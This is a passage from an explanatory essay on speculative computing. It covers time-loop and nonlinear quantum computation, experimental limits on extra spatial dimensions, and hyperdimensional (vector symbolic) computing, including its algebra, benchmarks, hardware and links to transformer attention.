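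This rule would make searching easy. To open a lock with a four-digit code, a programmer could put a simple machine in a time loop. If the machine receives the correct code, it sends the same code back in time. Otherwise it adds one and sends back the result, with 9999 becoming 0000. A wrong code alone would be inconsistent, because the machine would change it, and any mixture that included wrong codes would shift towards the correct one. The only consistent history is one in which the correct code circulates, although nobody searched for it.

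Aaronson and Watrous showed that time loops of this kind could solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. One example is whether White can force a win from a given position on a large Go board within a set number of moves.

The method puts a snapshot of an ordinary computer's memory in the loop, along with one extra bit. On each pass, the machine advances the snapshot by one step and leaves the bit unchanged. When the snapshot shows a finished calculation, the machine sets the bit to the answer, yes or no, and returns the snapshot to the start. The snapshots form a cycle in which the bit can keep only the correct value. The consistent history is an equal mixture of every snapshot in the cycle, each with the right answer.

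A time loop could not do more than this, because an ordinary computer with enough memory could follow the snapshots until they began to repeat. Aaronson and Watrous also showed, with a harder proof, that a quantum computer in a time loop would be no more powerful than an ordinary computer in one.

In *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016) found that the loop could solve the halting problem if there were no limit on how much information it could carry. The loop carries a record of a program's first steps. The machine replaces any false record with an empty one. If an accurate record shows the program stopping, the machine leaves it unchanged. If not, the machine tosses a coin to decide whether to add one more step or start again with an empty record.

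If the program eventually stops, incomplete records keep growing until they show the stop, so only the complete record is consistent. If the program never stops, the consistent history is a mixture with probability 1/2 for the empty record, 1/4 for one step, 1/8 for two, and so on. The user can see at once whether the record ends in a stop. Aaronson and colleagues also proved that these loops can't solve problems much harder than the halting problem.

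These theorems assume that the computer keeps working. A history in which its circuits melt and the wreckage goes round the loop would also be consistent, and might be the one that occurs. Deutsch expected that, if time loops exist, something similar would prevent them from doing hard calculations. Time loops are less powerful in other models. In one proposed by Lloyd and others, the only histories that can occur are those in which the loop's contents return to their starting state. Unless calculations that never end can also be ruled out, such a loop could not solve the halting problem.

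Nobody has observed a closed timelike curve. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain them, but Aaronson and colleagues note that creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density.

### Changing quantum mechanics

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the parts of a combined state evolve independently until a measurement. This property, called linearity, prevents the one part that contains the right answer from suppressing the rest. Daniel Abrams and Lloyd showed that a small departure from linearity could let a quantum computer solve NP-complete problems quickly.

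The proposed computer tests all 2^n candidates in a single combined state and puts the result in one qubit. If no candidate works, the qubit is exactly 0. If one works, the qubit is tilted away from 0 by an angle of about 1/2^n, which is far too small to detect. A nonlinear gate could roughly double this angle with each use, so about n uses would make the difference detectable.

Errors grow just as fast. With 100 binary choices the original tilt is about 8 × 10^-31, and a stray tilt of even 10^-20 would overwhelm it. Standard quantum error correction relies on linearity, so it may not work here. Abrams and Lloyd said their method did not need exponentially precise operations, but Aaronson could not find a way to build one of its gates without magnifying small errors. He thinks time loops might avoid this problem, because they would produce the doubling automatically and standard error correction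 would still work.

There is no sign of such nonlinearity. In 1989 physicists at the US standards institute tested the spins of beryllium ions for a version proposed by Steven Weinberg and found none. Most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would also allow signals faster than light.

Theoretical physicist Lucien Hardy proposed a less specific change in his 2007 paper on quantum gravity computers. In general relativity, matter affects which events can influence which others, and quantum theory makes variable quantities uncertain. Hardy reasoned that a theory combining the two might leave it undecided which of two events came first. A computer that used this effect could not run through a sequence of steps, so he developed a way to describe its inputs, gates and outputs without assuming a fixed order in time. He asked whether the lack of a fixed order could add computing power, but did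 not show that it would.

Aaronson had argued two years earlier that a theory does not define computation until it explains what it means for a user to enter a question and later receive an answer. Experimenters have since sent photons through two operations in a combination of both orders, but this effect does not involve gravity, and ordinary quantum computers can simulate it.

### Theorems and physical evidence

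| Machine | What it would add | What is proved | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer | Fast factoring and quantum simulation | Search gains only a square root | Working machines |
| Accelerating machine | Halting problem | Follows from its definition | None, and it conflicts with known limits |
| Malament–Hogarth spacetime | Halting problem | Possible in classical general relativity | Rotating black holes exist, but a usable inner horizon is doubtful |
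| Time loop | PSPACE, or the halting problem if unlimited in size | Holds under Deutsch's rule | None |
| Nonlinear quantum computer | NP-complete problems | Holds if the gates make no errors | Experiments found no nonlinearity |
| Hardy's computer | Unknown | No result on extra power | None |

Aaronson suggests treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, like the rule against signals faster than light. The principle would count against any theory that allows time loops, nonlinear quantum mechanics or unlimited precision. The proposals so far support him, since each one fails or depends on physics that nobody has observed. But the principle is less secure than the rule about signals, because no one has proved that NP-complete problems are hard even for ordinary computers. A fast enough algorithm for these problems would overturn it without new physics.

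## Extra dimensions of space

Extra dimensions of space would help a computer by bringing its parts closer together. This is a more modest benefit than that of time loops or endless computations, which would let it solve harder problems. Some writers imagine a "hyperdimensional" mind that extends into physical dimensions beyond the usual three. This idea is unrelated to hyperdimensional computing, which runs on ordinary chips.

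### Consciousness and string theory

A recent example is *Behind the Fabric of Spacetime* (Frenkel, 2025), an essay by a doctoral student in Johannesburg that was shortlisted for the Berggruen Prize. It proposes that conscious beings extend into a further dimension that measures what experience is like, as space measures where things are and time measures when. On this view, a brain is only the surface of a mind, much as the top of a whirlpool is part of the surface of the sea. A computer would be conscious if it extended into the same dimension, but Frenkel knows of no way to detect this. He does not claim that the extra dimension would make a mind faster.

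He relies mainly on string theory, which already needs extra dimensions. String theorists treat particles as tiny vibrating strings. Most versions of the theory are consistent only with nine dimensions of space, and M-theory, which unites those versions, needs ten. People notice only three, so the others must be hidden. The usual explanation is that they are curled up very tightly, like the surface of a garden hose, which looks like a line from far away even though an ant can walk around it. String theorists originally expected the curled-up dimensions to be close to the Planck length in size, far too small to test (Demiragli and Pomarol, 2023, *Extra Dimensions*). No experiment has confirmed string theory.

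Frenkel suggests that some of these dimensions measure experience instead of distance. He argues that quantum mechanics relies on i, the square root of −1, and that a length of 4i metres makes no sense, so i may refer to something outside space and time. But a complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers with a rule for multiplying them, and multiplying by i is a quarter-turn in a plane. Electrical engineers use i to describe alternating currents without assuming an extra dimension, and physicists use it in quantum mechanics to describe the turning arrows behind the Margolus–Levitin bound.

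Frenkel acknowledges that he is not a physicist and has no mathematical version of his idea, and he challenges critics to prove that the dimensions cannot be experiential. But the burden of proof is his. In string theory, strings vibrate in the extra dimensions and gravity spreads through them, so Frenkel would have to show how both could happen in a scale of pleasure and pain. He is right that the mathematics does not always describe ordinary space. *The Phenomenology of the Dark Dimension and Non-Supersymmetric Strings* (Vafa, 2026) reviews some solutions that are "non-geometric", but nothing in them refers to experience.

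### What extra dimensions would be worth

More dimensions would give each part of a computer more neighbours. At a fixed signal speed, the number of parts that a signal can reach grows as the delay to the power d, where d is the number of dimensions. Doubling the delay lets a signal reach eight times as many parts in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six. A cube of N parts is therefore N^(1/d) parts wide. For 10^11 parts, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, the widths are:

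| Dimensions of space | Width in parts | Reduction from three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,600 | none |
| 4 | 560 | 8-fold |
| 6 | 68 | 68-fold |
| 9 | 17 | 280-fold |

Doubling the dimensions from three to six thus makes the path across the machine about 70 times shorter. The path from corner to corner shrinks by a factor closer to 50, because a six-dimensional cube has a longer diagonal relative to its width than a three-dimensional one. Adding more dimensions soon stops helping. In 37 dimensions the machine would be only two parts wide, about 2,300 times narrower than in three, and it could not get any narrower.

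Since no signal travels faster than light, a 70-fold reduction in distance could make a unified mind up to 70 times faster. Light would cross a brain-sized machine in about 5 × 10^-12 seconds instead of 3.3 × 10^-10. This would be a large improvement by chip-design standards, but the crossing would still take about 9 × 10^31 Planck times.

### Six-dimensional wiring in three-dimensional space

Engineers can already get part of this benefit, because the pattern of links in a network can have more dimensions than the space it occupies. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku connects nearly 159,000 processors in a six-dimensional pattern. Each processor has links in six independent directions, and some of those links are longer cables.

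With 10^11 parts, a message between opposite corners of a three-dimensional grid passes through about 14,000 links, compared with about 400 in a six-dimensional grid. Using fewer links saves a lot of time if most of the delay occurs at the switches, but much less if it occurs in the wires, since the two corners may still be on opposite sides of the room.

The extra wires also take up space. Any cut that divides the six-dimensional grid in half crosses at least 1.5 × 10^9 links, but a slice through the original three-dimensional cube has room for only 2 × 10^7 parts. If each wire is as thick as a part, the machine has to be about eight times wider to fit them. Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus is mostly wiring for a similar reason.

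### Measuring gravity over short distances

Physicists look for extra dimensions by measuring how gravity weakens with distance. In three dimensions, gravity spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so halving the distance between two objects makes the force four times stronger. With one extra dimension, halving the distance would make the force eight times stronger if the objects were already much closer together than the size of that dimension.

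Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020), in *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r^2 Law*, used two thin platinum discs with matching patterns of holes. One hung from a fibre while the other rotated close to it, so gravity twisted the hanging disc back and forth as the holes passed each other. A gold-coated foil between the discs blocked electrical forces. Newton's law fitted the results at every separation from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres. The team concluded that the largest extra dimension must have a radius below 30 micrometres, or a circumference below about 190 micrometres. Vibrations kept them from measuring at smaller separations.

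This was still the standard limit in 2026. *TransPlanckian Censorship on Dark Dimension Inflation* (2026) uses it for a circular dimension and uses 40 micrometres for a dimension shaped like a line segment. The Particle Data Group's *Limits on R from Deviations in Gravitational Force Law* lists a limit of 37 micrometres for two dimensions of equal size.

### Looking for missing momentum

Particle colliders set tighter limits when there are several extra dimensions. *The Hierarchy Problem and New Dimensions at a Millimeter* (Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Dvali, 1998) suggested that gravity seems weak because it spreads into extra dimensions that other forces cannot enter. Gravity would then become strong at energies that colliders might reach, a few trillion electronvolts (TeV), and collisions could produce gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. A graviton would escape into the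 extra dimensions, carrying momentum with it. Detectors would record a spray of particles moving one way and nothing moving the other way to balance it.

*Search for new phenomena in events with an energetic jet* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2021) looked for such events in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider from 2015 to 2018 and found a number consistent with ordinary particle physics. *Projected sensitivity to the ADD large extra dimensions model* (Gürpınar Güler, 2026) lists the resulting limits on the energy at which gravity becomes strong. A formula in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) converts these energies into sizes of the extra dimensions.

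| Equal extra dimensions | Gravity becomes strong above | Largest possible radius | Atoms that fit around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2 TeV | 4 × 10^-6 m | 120,000 |
| 3 | 8.5 TeV | 10^-10 m | 3 |
| 4 | 7.1 TeV | 5 × 10^-13 m | none |
| 6 | 5.9 TeV | 2.5 × 10^-15 m | none |

Some physicists take the converted length to be the distance around the dimension, which would make each radius about six times smaller. Either way, the six-dimensional computer described above would not fit. It needs three extra dimensions with room for 68 parts in each, but three equal ones have room for at most three atoms. Gürpınar Güler projects that a future 100-kilometre collider could lower the limit for two dimensions to about one micrometre.

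Observations of neutron stars may already limit extra dimensions to a much smaller size. A supernova should leave a cloud of gravitons trapped around the resulting neutron star, and their decay would keep the star warmer than astronomers observe. Demiragli and Pomarol report that the energy for two extra dimensions must therefore be above 1,700 TeV, which corresponds to a radius of less than 2 × 10^-10 metres. The limit is weaker if the gravitons decay mainly into unknown particles.

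A single extra dimension could be larger than each of several equal ones. Vafa argues that string theory and the observed weakness of dark energy (whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe) together point to a "dark dimension" between 0.1 and 10 micrometres in size. He also shows that a change in this dimension's size could explain recent hints that dark energy varies over time. But this explanation fits the data only about as well as a standard formula does, so the data are weak evidence for an extra dimension.

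Large extra dimensions would also make Planck-speed thought harder. The usual Planck time assumes that gravity follows the same law down to the smallest distances. If gravity becomes strong at 11.2 TeV, the corresponding time is about 6 × 10^-29 seconds, or 10^15 times longer than the usual value. With Vafa's dark dimension, it is about 10^9 to 10^10 times longer. Known physics would therefore become unreliable at speeds much slower than enthusiasts hope for.

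### Why matter and light would stay behind

All these sizes apply to dimensions that only gravity and perhaps a few unfamiliar particles can enter. A dimension that light could also enter would need a radius below about 5 × 10^-20 metres, according to collider results in the Particle Data Group's *Limits on 1/R = M_c*. That is more than 10,000 times smaller than a proton.

The limit is so strict because a particle moving around a curled-up dimension would look to us like a heavier particle. A whole number of its wavelengths must fit around the circle, so each known particle would have a series of heavier copies. For a radius of one micrometre, the first copy of the photon would have a mass equivalent to only 0.2 electronvolts, and experiments would have found it long ago.

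Atoms would also be very different. Electrons fill an atom's shells in order because no two can be in the same state. If they could circle an extra dimension one micrometre in radius, each could have a different motion around it using less than a ten-millionth of an electronvolt of extra energy. Nearly all of an atom's electrons could then fit into the lowest shell, and ordinary chemistry would disappear.

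Models with larger dimensions avoid this by trapping matter and light on a brane, a three-dimensional surface within the larger space. *Beyond the Standard Model* (2016) calls them braneworld models, to distinguish them from models in which every particle can enter the extra dimensions. String theory offers a natural way to trap matter and light. Many particles are strings with two ends that must stay attached to a brane. Gravitons are closed loops with no ends, so they can leave the brane.

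In Arkani-Hamed and colleagues' model, a particle could leave the brane if a collision gave it about one TeV. This is more than 100,000 times the energy that holds a proton in a nucleus, so no atom could leave intact. Because an electron's electric field cannot spread into the extra dimensions, the field would form a narrow tube that ties the electron to the brane. At the tension Arkani-Hamed's group estimates, stretching the tube by one micrometre would take about 800,000 joules. Long before it stretched that far, the tube would either pull the electron back or snap, leaving opposite charges at the broken ends.

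### What a computer would need

The first requirement is an extra dimension big enough to hold many parts. If one existed at the 30-micrometre limit and ordinary circuits could somehow enter it, it would hold about 3,800 layers of parts spaced 50 nanometres apart. A brain-sized machine could then shrink to a sixteenth of its original width. A dimension one micrometre around would hold 20 layers, and the machine would shrink to a little over a third of its original width.

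The dimension would also have to stay the same size, which *Stabilization of Sub-Millimeter Dimensions* treats as the main theoretical problem that large extra dimensions create.

The parts would have to be made of something that can leave the brane and still hold together. Besides gravitons, the leading candidate is the right-handed neutrino, a hypothetical particle that would feel no known force except gravity. *Searching for a Dark Dimension Right-handed Neutrino in KATRIN* (2025) explains that such particles could account for the tiny masses of ordinary neutrinos. Vafa's model includes a new force that would act on them, but its carrier would be so heavy that the force could reach no further than about 2 × 10^-18 metres.

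Only gravity would then connect the parts, and it is far too weak. If the builders found hidden matter as dense as rock and shaped it into grains one micrometre wide, two touching grains would attract each other with an energy of about 10^-34 joules. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a logic gate driven by this attraction would need more than a second per step.

An undiscovered long-range force could solve this problem, but the builders could not simply copy atoms. In 1917 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest showed that a force like electricity or gravity gives no stable orbits in a space with more than three dimensions. Demiragli and Pomarol mention that hidden matter might also live on its own brane. But if that brane had three dimensions like ours, a computer built on it would have no more room for neighbouring parts than one built here.

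The builders could instead keep all the parts on our brane and send only signals through the extra dimension. If both the brane and the surrounding space are flat, this gains nothing, because the straight line between two points on the brane lies within it. A shortcut would exist only if the brane were folded or the surrounding space curved in the right way. The signals would also have to be gravitons or other particles that barely interact with ordinary matter, and no one has detected an individual graviton.

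## Hyperdimensional computing: long vectors on ordinary chips

Hyperdimensional computing is a way of programming ordinary computers that represents each item of information, such as a letter, a colour or a whole picture, as a list of about 10,000 numbers. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and the number of entries its dimension, so the method needs no extra dimensions of space. A list of 10,000 bits is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space in the same sense that a person's height, weight and age are a point in a three-dimensional one.

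Pentti Kanerva and Tony Plate independently developed the algebra in the 1990s, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Computation Reimagines Artificial Intelligence*. Kanerva named the method in a 2009 tutorial, *Hyperdimensional Computing*. Many researchers call its forms vector symbolic architectures. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) compares eleven of them. The simplest uses vectors of 0s and 1s.

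### Why random vectors are nearly unrelated

To represent a new concept, a programmer in effect tosses a coin for each of 10,000 bits. Two vectors made this way differ at any given place with probability 1/2, so the number of places where they differ has

mean = 10,000 × 1/2 = 5,000

standard deviation = √(10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 50

Two random vectors have less than a one-in-a-million chance of differing in fewer than 4,760 places. A million random vectors form 5 × 10^11 pairs, and the chance that even one of them differs in fewer than 4,600 places is about one in 3,000. A programmer can therefore keep drawing new vectors without checking them against the old ones.

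Short vectors lack this property. Two random ten-bit vectors differ in five places on average, but about one pair in 18 differs in two or fewer.

### Three operations

| Operation | Formula | Each bit of the result | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | A * B | 1 if the two bits differ, 0 if they match | A pair, such as "colour is red" |
| Bundling | [A + B + C] | The majority value, or a coin toss if tied | A set |
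| Permutation | ρA | The bits of A in a fixed new order | Position in a sequence |

Binding A and B produces a vector that resembles neither. Binding the result with either vector recovers the other, because A * A is all 0s and so A * (A * B) = B. Bundling produces a vector that resembles every vector in the bundle. Permutation shuffles a vector so that it looks unrelated to the original, and reversing the shuffle restores it.

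Every result also has 10,000 bits, so it can go directly into another operation. Binding distributes over bundling, as multiplication does over addition: A * [B + C] = [A * B + A * C]. This lets a programmer work on everything in a bundle at once.

### The dollar of Mexico

Kanerva shows how the operations combine by asking what in Mexico corresponds to the dollar in the United States, a question he took up again in *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"* (2010). The programmer draws six random vectors: X for "country", Y for "currency", U for the United States, M for Mexico, D for the dollar and P for the peso. Each country's record is a bundle of two pairs:

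A = [X * U + Y * D]

B = [X * M + Y * P]

Binding the dollar to the American record reveals the dollar's role there:

D * A = [D * X * U + D * Y * D] = [D * X * U + Y]

The two Ds cancel, which leaves Y, "currency", plus a term that resembles nothing the programmer has stored. Binding this result to the Mexican record gives four terms:

D * U * M, Y * X * M, D * X * U * Y * P, and P

In the last term the two Ys have cancelled. Only P matches a stored vector, and the other three terms act as noise.

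A bundle of two pairs differs from each pair in a quarter of its places, because the pairs disagree in half their places and a coin toss settles each tie. Binding two vectors with independent error rates f and g gives a result with an error rate of f + g − 2fg, which is 3/8 when f and g are both 1/4. The answer therefore differs from P in about 3,750 places and from an unrelated vector in about 5,000, a gap of 25 standard deviations.

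In the last step, called clean-up, the computer compares the noisy answer with every vector that has a meaning and returns the closest, which is the exact vector for "peso".

The same algebra can apply a rule learned from a single example, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother, but it fails on some equally simple rules. Given that Anna is Bill's mother and Bill is Cid's brother, it should infer that Anna is Cid's mother, but its result is closer to the statement that Bill is Cid's brother. Kanerva traces the failure to relations that appear in both the premise and the conclusion.

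### How much noise and how many items

If a third of a 10,000-bit vector's bits flip at random, it differs from the original in 3,333 places and from unrelated vectors in about 5,000, so clean-up still finds the right one. Even a similar vector causes little confusion. If A and B differ in only 2,500 places and a third of A's bits flip, the damaged A is about 3,333 places from the original and 4,167 from B.

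Bundling creates noise of its own, which limits how much a vector can hold. The table extends the calculation above to larger bundles. Its last column shows how far the answer would be from "peso" if each country's record contained that many pairs.

| Items in each bundle | Places where the bundle differs from an item | Places where the answer differs from "peso" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 3,750 |
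| 10 | 3,770 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 4,970 |
| 1,000 | 4,870 | 4,997 |

Unrelated vectors differ in 5,000 places, give or take 50. A computer can therefore tell whether an item is in a bundle of 100, but it can't answer the currency question from records with that many items. With 1,000 items, even the membership test becomes unreliable, because about one unrelated vector in 160 would match the bundle as well as a typical member does.

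This fits the working assumption in Kanerva's *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) that a 10,000-dimensional system can handle up to ten vectors at a time. It has to store longer structures in pieces. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports a much higher capacity, about 200 items in only 1,024 dimensions, because the task was easier. It tested whether each item in a vocabulary of 400 belonged to the bundle, and a stricter threshold halved the capacity.

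Long vectors don't let a chip store more information. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds that many versions of the method can retrieve about half a bit per component. At that rate, a 10,000-component vector would yield about 5,000 bits, half of what an ordinary 10,000-bit memory stores. In exchange, the vectors resist errors, and a chip can compute on their contents without unpacking them. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) connects these vectors with Bloom filters, compact data structures that programmers have long used to test whether an item is in a set.

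### Recognising languages

One of the best-known experiments asked a laptop to identify 21 European languages from their spelling. Kanerva describes how his group gave random vectors to 26 letters and the space. The program encoded each three-letter sequence by permuting the first letter twice and the second once, then binding all three. "The" became

ρρT * ρH * E

It made a profile of each language by adding up these vectors over about a million characters of text. It then made a profile of each test sentence in the same way and chose the language with the most similar profile. It identified 97.3% of 21,000 sentences correctly. Training and testing together took less than eight minutes, with one pass through the data.

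This is impressive for such a simple program, but the task suits it. There are only 27³, or 19,683, possible three-letter sequences, so an ordinary program could use a table about twice as long as the vector to count how often each one occurs.

### Raven's progressive matrices

Raven's matrices are a harder test, used to measure abstract reasoning in people. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from eight options. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at IBM and ETH Zurich that uses a neural network to process the pictures and vector algebra to reason about them.

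The researchers gave a random vector of 512 components, each +1 or −1, to each of 5 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 shades and 22 positions. Binding one vector from each group gives a distinct vector for each of 6,600 possible objects. Binding is needed because adding the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "triangle" would not show which shape was red. They trained the network to turn a picture into the bundle of its objects' vectors.

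To find the rule behind a puzzle, the system represents a number v as v copies of a base vector e bound together, written e^v. This requires a form of binding in which copies of the same vector don't cancel out. Binding e² to e³ gives e⁵, so binding adds the numbers. If the third picture in each of the first two rows contains as many objects as the other two combined, the system can detect this pattern and apply it to the last row. When a value is uncertain, the system bundles the possible values, weighted by probability, and tests their combinations together.

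| System | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's vector system | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| SCL (neural network) | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| DCNet (neural network) | 93.6% | 49.4% |
| PrAE (neural network with symbolic rules) | 60.3% | 71.1% |
| People | 84.4% | not given |

The original RAVEN puzzles have a flaw that lets a program work out the right option without looking at the grid. I-RAVEN removes this flaw, which is why DCNet's score falls sharply. Quanta Magazine contrasted IBM's result of nearly 88% with less than 61% for purely neural systems, but this leaves out SCL, a neural network that came within four percentage points of IBM's result. The vector system was therefore slightly better than the best neural network in the comparison.

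The vector system's claimed 244-fold speedup is over a symbolic program that searches every possible rule, not a neural network. It applies to puzzles whose pictures have room for nine objects, where the time for 2,000 puzzles fell from nearly 11 days to about an hour. When the pictures had room for only four objects, the vector system took 11 times longer than the search.

The researchers also supplied the possible rules, and trained a separate model for each of seven picture layouts. The standard encoding could not recognise objects whose combination of attributes was missing from the training data. A modified encoding recognised up to 72% of them. The results therefore show that vectors can link perception to rules, but not that the system could discover the rules of an unfamiliar problem.

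### Computing inside memory

Most chips use much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Hyperdimensional computing suits hardware that does the arithmetic inside the memory, because each bit needs only simple operations and a few wrong bits have little effect on the result.

*In-memory hyperdimensional computing* (Karunaratne, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this with phase-change memory. Each cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when its atoms are disordered, so it can store a 1 or a 0. To compare a query with a stored vector, the chip applies a voltage to the cells wherever the query has a 1. The currents through the conducting cells add up on a shared wire, and the total shows how many 1s the two vectors have in common.

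The team used 760,000 cells and 10,000-bit vectors to classify news stories and identify languages, and a smaller part of the system to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals. Accuracy was close to that of software. They estimated from a full circuit design that the system would use 431 nanojoules per query, about a sixth of the 2,580 used by a conventional chip running the same method. The search itself used 118 times less energy, but ordinary circuits around the memory used most of the total. These figures don't show how the system compares with neural networks.

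Long vectors cope well with random errors, but the experiment also showed that engineers still have to deal with errors that follow a pattern. Conductance varied systematically from one part of the chip to another, and in simulations this cut language accuracy to 82.5%. Splitting each vector into ten pieces and scattering them across the chip raised it to 96%.

Reported energy savings are often larger when the comparison is with less efficient hardware. *Energy Efficient In-memory Hyperdimensional Encoding for Spatio-temporal Signal Processing* (2021) simulated a similar encoder and reports 284 times better energy efficiency than a low-power general-purpose computer, but only 1.8 to 8.8 times better than a dedicated digital circuit. *MIMHD* (2021) reports that earlier in-memory designs with binary vectors lost accuracy and needed more than 10,000 dimensions, which wasted energy. Using two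 or three bits per component allowed shorter vectors.

Neural networks can use in-memory hardware too, since they also consist largely of multiplications and sums. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a new IBM memory cell with nearly six bits of precision. As such cells improve, hyperdimensional computing's tolerance of imprecise hardware becomes less of an advantage.

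### Accuracy and energy against neural networks

The strongest direct comparisons from 2025 come from factories. *Domain-Aware Hyperdimensional Computing for Edge Smart Manufacturing* (2025) compares the method with several neural networks on a machining task:

| Model | Accuracy | Energy to train |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperdimensional | 89.9% | 749 J |
| Convolutional network | 89.2% | 37,705 J |
| Recurrent network | 86.5% | 54,167 J |
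| Transformer | 84.7% | 31,462 J |
| Convolutional recurrent network | 80.9% | 97,191 J |

The hyperdimensional model matched the best network with a fiftieth of the energy. On images from metal 3D printing, it scored 95%, compared with 89% to 91% for three conventional image networks. Training it took about 16 joules, at least 300 times less than any other model. A vision transformer scored 48%, probably more because the training set was small than because of a general weakness, since transformers usually need a lot of data.

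*Hyperdimensional Computing for Sustainable Manufacturing* (Hoang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found similar savings when predicting the shape quality of machined parts. Hyperdimensional computing was about as accurate as common AI models but used 200 times less energy for training and 175 to 1,000 times less for each prediction.

Most of the saving in training comes from making fewer passes through the data. A neural network adjusts its parameters over many passes, whereas a basic hyperdimensional classifier can add up its examples in one. This works well when the classes are easy to separate after a fixed encoding. It is much less clear that the method could replace the many layers of learned features in a large language model. Even the model in the table that used the most energy needed only about enough to boil a mug of water, so these experiments are weak evidence about savings at the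 scale of a data centre.

More dimensions don't always help either. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proved that with majority voting, worst-case and average accuracy in its classification model fall as the dimension rises. Its method reached 91.12% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with only 64 dimensions, but small convolutional networks exceed 99% on the same images.

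Hyperdimensional computing and neural networks also overlap. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) places the method among the simplest neural architectures, and *THDC* (2026) trains hyperdimensional models with backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks. Training this way may improve accuracy, but the repeated passes would use up some of the energy that single-pass training saves.

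Some researchers have much larger ambitions for hyperdimensional computing. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) proposes it as a basis for artificial general intelligence, treating long binary vectors as sets. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) suggests that special memory could take over some of the similarity searches in large language models, but in October 2026 it still described this as a research path. Abbas Rahimi, one of the designers of IBM's Raven system, told Quanta Magazine that large problems would need very efficient hardware, and asked how a machine could efficiently search a billion items.

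### Links with transformers

The transformer, the design behind most large language models, already represents each token as a long vector. In its attention step, the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token. The output for one token is a weighted sum of the values, in which token j has a weight proportional to

exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of components in a key, and q · kⱼ measures how well the query and key match, so tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most. This resembles the clean-up step, in which a noisy vector retrieves the stored vector most like it. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) links attention to Kanerva's 1988 memory design, in which a query activates many storage locations with addresses similar to the query, and the memory combines their contents.

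Dhayalkar (2025) takes the comparison further in *Attention as Binding*, treating keys as roles such as "currency", values as the things that fill them, and attention as approximate unbinding. The residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, would then be a bundle. He suggests that language models confuse variables when their bundles become too noisy, and proposes ways to measure how closely a model fits this description.

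His account is an interpretation, and he lists several places where it fails. Learned keys can't be relied on to be unrelated, one attention unit may do several jobs, and attention may spread across many tokens. A more basic difference is that standard attention stores a separate key and value for every token instead of binding them into one vector. Its memory therefore grows with the text, while a hyperdimensional record stays the same size but gets noisier as more is added.

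Other mathematical descriptions also fit attention. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) treats attention as a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby examples, and uses this view to derive and test variants of attention. Attention's resemblance to hyperdimensional computing is therefore weak evidence that transformers reason by binding and unbinding.

The evidence for bundling is better. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks could store more features than they had dimensions, provided few features were active at once. The networks represented features as directions that overlapped only slightly, using the same geometry as Kanerva's random vectors. But the networks learned those directions instead of drawing them at random, and storing features together doesn't require binding. *Hyperdimensional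 Probe* (2025) uses the algebra to decode a language model's internal vectors, which could be useful even if the model doesn't compute this way.

### Where the 10,000 dimensions are

A vector of 10,000 bits occupies 1,250 bytes, so the main memory of one Rubin chip could hold about 230 million of them. Each dimension of a vector is a position in that memory. Two vectors that are close together in 10,000-dimensional space can be stored at opposite ends of the chip, and a signal between them still has to cross the silicon. Hyperdimensional computing therefore doesn't provide the shorter paths that extra spatial dimensions would.

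Hyperdimensional computing doesn't increase serial speed much either. A chip with enough circuits can process all 10,000 bits at once, which raises throughput, but the steps of the currency question still have to happen in order. The method also can't solve problems that Turing machines can't, because ordinary computers can run all of it.

Landauer's limit applies to clean-up as it does to any other error correction. Restoring a vector after a third of its bits have flipped removes about 9,200 bits of disorder. The computer also needs a reliable list of correct vectors and a reliable program, and Kanerva notes that conventional programs on conventional computers still control hyperdimensional systems. Tolerance of errors may therefore be less useful than it seems for exotic computers, several of which would need almost perfect accuracy in the designs described in earlier sections.

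On ordinary chips, the same tolerance could let engineers use lower voltages and cheaper, less precise parts. If the hundredfold savings found in factory tasks also held for large models, AI would become much cheaper to run, but its transistors would not switch any faster.

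## The theory that brains already use Planck-scale physics

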